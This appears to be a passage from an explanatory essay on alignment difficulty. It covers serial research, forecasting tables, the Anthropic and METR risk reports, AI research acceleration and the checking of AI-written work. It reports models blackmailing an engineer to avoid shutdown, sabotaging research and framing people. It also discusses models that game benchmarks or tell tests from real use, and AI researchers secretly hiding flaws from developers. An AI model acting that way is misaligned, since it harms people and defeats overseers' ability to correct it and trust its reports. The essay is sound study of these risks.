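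He thinks that studying the behaviour of existing systems can mostly be done in parallel, since many people can make observations at once, but that finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is more serial. As he reads the history of quantum physics and parts of mathematics, progress often had to wait for a new generation that learned a flawed framework well enough to see past it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough. The 25 years in his example is a guess, and he calls it optimistic.

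Soares also argues that alignment researchers' efforts do not combine in the way that would let a team four times as large finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each gifted newcomer starts a separate research programme instead. He sees no synergy between Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme and Paul Christiano's, and thinks John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither. Soares has tried to get several leading researchers to work in the same direction, without success. Assistants and other support might double one such researcher's pace. But if every programme would succeed after exactly 30 years, starting more of them would not produce a solution any sooner.

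How much extra people help depends on why a programme takes 30 years. Suppose ten people start independent programmes. If each needs 30 years of study, give or take five, the fastest will typically take about 22 years. But if each person is waiting for an idea that arrives at a constant hazard rate, with an average wait of 30 years, the first success will come after three years on average. Soares is describing something closer to long study, and he grants that more people would help a little. The three-year figure assumes that every programme would eventually succeed, and nobody knows whether that is true.

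### Replies to Soares

Christiano doubts that safety work is harder to divide among researchers than other AI research. If both are equally hard to divide, adding many researchers wouldn't bring AGI much closer either, and alignment would be at no special disadvantage. The success of scaling counts against this reply, because developers could make much of that progress by using more money and hardware.

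Other critics reply that developers may not need a theory of minds. Practical methods could be enough if they worked on the next system, and each safe system could then help improve the methods for its successor. Alignment methods would have to stay ahead of capabilities, perhaps because developers agreed to hold back systems they could not yet align. Soares's defenders answer that a project can take on many engineers only after somebody has worked out how to do it in principle.

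Some serial work may also be impossible to start early. Interpretability researchers could make sense of most features in large image-recognition networks, but not in small ones trained on handwritten digits. Someone who had started on the small networks ten years earlier might have learned little.

### A scale from steam engines to P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested a way to hold both views at once, using a scale of how hard AI safety might be. The scale runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, to impossible. Engineers built steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the theory behind them. Apollo was an enormous job, but its planners could list the steps, while nobody yet has the idea needed to solve P versus NP. Olah thinks nobody can be confident where alignment falls, so researchers should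 spread their probability over the whole scale.

The table applies this to two imaginary forecasters. They agree on how likely people are to solve each kind of problem within ten years and disagree only about which kind alignment is. The 14% is the earlier figure for four missing ideas that must come one after another, and the other numbers are invented.

| Difficulty | Chance of solving it in ten years | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability |
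|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Steam engine | 90% | 25% | 10% |
| Apollo | 60% | 35% | 10% |
| P versus NP | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| Impossible | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| **Overall chance of success** | | **52%** | **22%** |

Believing that alignment is probably an engineering problem doesn't justify a plan that works only if that's true, because even the optimist gives failure a 48% chance.

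### Evidence from current systems

In 2025 Anthropic found that AI models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude. In the paper's tests, an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved 22% of the time in scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

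Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well, the obvious remedy, cut the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also gave ethical reasons for the good behaviour, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The researchers then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. These worked equally well with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

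Training on near-copies of a test can also stop the bad behaviour in the test without fixing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained that way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. Earlier stages of training matter too. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if the developers had first trained them on different documents about their intended behaviour.

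Like the builders of early steam engines, Kutasov and colleagues found out what works by experiment, and they admit that they don't fully understand why it works. Their results support the view that developers can improve alignment without a theory of minds. The results are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, which the researchers say nobody yet knows how to align. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers could not rule out failures that their tests missed.

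A pessimist would also have expected some success with systems this weak. Suppose the chance of a result like this was 95% if alignment is trivial, 90% if it is like the steam engine, 80% if it is like Apollo, and 70% in the two hardest cases. The pessimist in the table should then raise the overall chance of success from 22% to 24%, and the optimist from 52% to 55%. A similar success with a system that could plausibly have defeated its developers' tests would be much stronger evidence.

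The lack of a disaster so far is weak evidence for a similar reason. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's own report. If it is right, models like these would probably have been safe even with mediocre alignment, so we can't learn much from their record about how hard alignment is.

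Models that are safe only because they are weak may not stay safe for long. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its own argument.

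### Sorting research by how people can check it

If alignment needs new ideas, a pessimist has more reason than an optimist to hope that AI can supply them. In the earlier calculation, the chance of success rose from 14% to 74% if AI made three of the four missing ideas arrive five times faster but did not speed up the fourth. Using 74% in the table's P versus NP row raises the optimist's overall chance from 52% to 67% and the pessimist's from 22% to 52%.

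Whether AI can help this much may depend on how people would check its work. In a later essay in his series on alignment, Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it. Some research can be judged by a single number, such as how often a model cheats on a task. In most natural science, people run experiments and interpret the results, and in mathematics they check proofs. He calls the rest conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, conceptual research includes working out how future systems might fail before anyone can build them, and combining many kinds of evidence into a case that a system is safe.

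Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging experiments and proofs, but a much weaker record of judging arguments alone. Philosophers can disagree for generations, and alignment researchers already disagree about which alignment research is good.

By this standard, general relativity was not conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Carlsmith asks how much untestable theory anyone needed to build rockets or nuclear reactors. His category only partly overlaps with Soares's serial work. For example, a new theory of minds might take 25 years of serial work to find but only a week to test, so it would not count as conceptual research.

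Carlsmith plans to automate the testable research first. He aims for an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He considers this a better target than an aligned superintelligence because people who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build this more modest system, while the reverse may not be true.

Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on ways of checking AI's work. They could test whether a debate between two AI systems helps people spot a bad argument, whether interpretability tools reveal deliberate sabotage, and whether a model that works honestly on questions people can check also does so on ones they can't. With better ways of checking, people could begin to trust AI with conceptual research.

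The plan would be circular if building the first trustworthy AI researcher required a lot of conceptual research, because people would need AI's help before they had an AI they could trust to give it. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it doesn't, and that it mainly requires much more of the experimental work researchers already do. He also worries about ordinary shortages of time, computing power and, because the field is young, examples of good alignment research.

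Another danger is that the AIs doing the research might secretly be working against their developers. Carlsmith says that using such systems at all should scare people. If developers had to use them, he would expect better results from experimental work than from conceptual work, because people can check experiments more thoroughly.

### What AI already contributes to AI research

OpenAI published two reports titled *Research acceleration* (2026), one in September and one on 18 November. In the second, it estimated how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the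 improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

These rates are still low for long projects. Agents would finish a project that needed four of the shorter tasks in a row about 4% of the time, if nobody stepped in and each success were independent. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

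Finishing a delegated task is different from having the idea behind it. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the report criticised the agents' research judgement and credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's leading models. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

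METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were also improving faster, at 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thought help from AI probably explained most of the increase. The estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

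These figures cover AI research in general. If AI speeds up capability work more than alignment work, alignment could fall further behind. Suppose dangerous systems were ten years away and alignment still needed one idea that would take five years to find on average. The chance of finding the idea in time would be 86%. If AI then made capabilities advance 1.9 times faster but didn't speed up the search for the idea, only 5.3 years would remain, and the chance would fall to 65%.

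### A problem with a checkable answer

In mathematics, AI made its fastest progress where people could check answers easily. Some alignment problems also have answers that are easy to check. Suppose developers want training data that will stop a model from blackmailing people, even in situations unlike any in the data. An AI system could write a data set, train a copy of the model on it, and count the failures on a hidden test. Thousands of agents could do this at once and discard the data sets that don't work.

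AI already does part of this job. Kutasov and colleagues directed Claude to write the advice examples they used. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%.

But a hidden test is a weaker check than a proof assistant. Suppose AI produces 1,000 data sets, and a model trained on any of them has a true failure rate of 3%. If each model is tested on 500 scenarios, it will fail 15 on average. But the luckiest of the 1,000 models will very probably fail five or fewer, an apparent rate of 1% at most. Developers who picked that model's data set would think they had made an improvement, when the lower rate was only due to chance.

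They could find the mistake by testing the winner on 500 new scenarios. This takes far less work than the search did, so AI could still make the research much faster. A model that could distinguish both tests from ordinary use would be a harder problem, because neither result would show how it behaves outside them.

### A problem without one

Good test results would not settle whether a company can safely let a much more capable AI system run its research, because the company could see how the system behaves with real power only by giving it that power, and a mistake might be irreversible. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to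 do well on them.

AI could write arguments about this question quickly, but people would have to judge them. Suppose it writes 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound, and expert reviewers accept 80% of the sound arguments and 20% of the unsound ones. They will accept 80 sound arguments and 180 unsound ones, so only 31% of the accepted arguments will be sound. Writing ten times as many arguments wouldn't change that percentage. Training the AI to convince the reviewers might well lower it, since the unsound arguments would become more persuasive too.

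Better reviewing would help much more. If reviewers accepted only 1% of unsound arguments, they would accept nine of them, and 90% of the arguments they accepted would be sound. Carlsmith hopes that automated experiments can produce this kind of improvement. Researchers could measure a reviewing method's error rate on questions whose answers they know, but they would still have to assume that the rate is similar on open questions.

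### How the comparison with mathematics can mislead

Success in mathematics may make AI look more useful for alignment than it will be. Alignment researchers, unlike mathematicians, study systems that might deceive them, and a misaligned system helping with the research might hide flaws in its own work. Mistakes in mathematics are also easy to correct. In October OpenAI withdrew three AI-written manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others on the same day. A company that wrongly trusted a powerful system might not be able to reverse its decision.

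On the other hand, the comparison may make alignment look harder than it is, because most sciences advance without anything like a proof assistant. Alignment researchers also have some advantages over other scientists. They can copy the system they are studying, repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows, and record every number inside the network, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain. Questions can also become testable as AI improves. Researchers could once only argue about whether a model might pretend to be aligned, but they can now test this with experiments.

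Developers also need only good evidence about the next system, not a proof that covers every possible one, and they can decline to build that system if the evidence is poor. Other industries will want AI whose work they can trust on hard-to-check problems, such as finding new cancer treatments. Carlsmith expects them to fund better evaluation methods, though these methods may arrive too late for alignment.

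AI might shorten the serial work that Soares thinks extra people can't. His 25-year estimate is for human researchers, and a system that thinks ten times faster could in principle get through the same sequence of thoughts in two and a half years. Claude's part in the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can help with long chains of reasoning, but Lean could confirm each step of that proof before anyone built on it. If an argument has ten steps that nobody can check, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 35% chance of being right, however quickly AI produced it.
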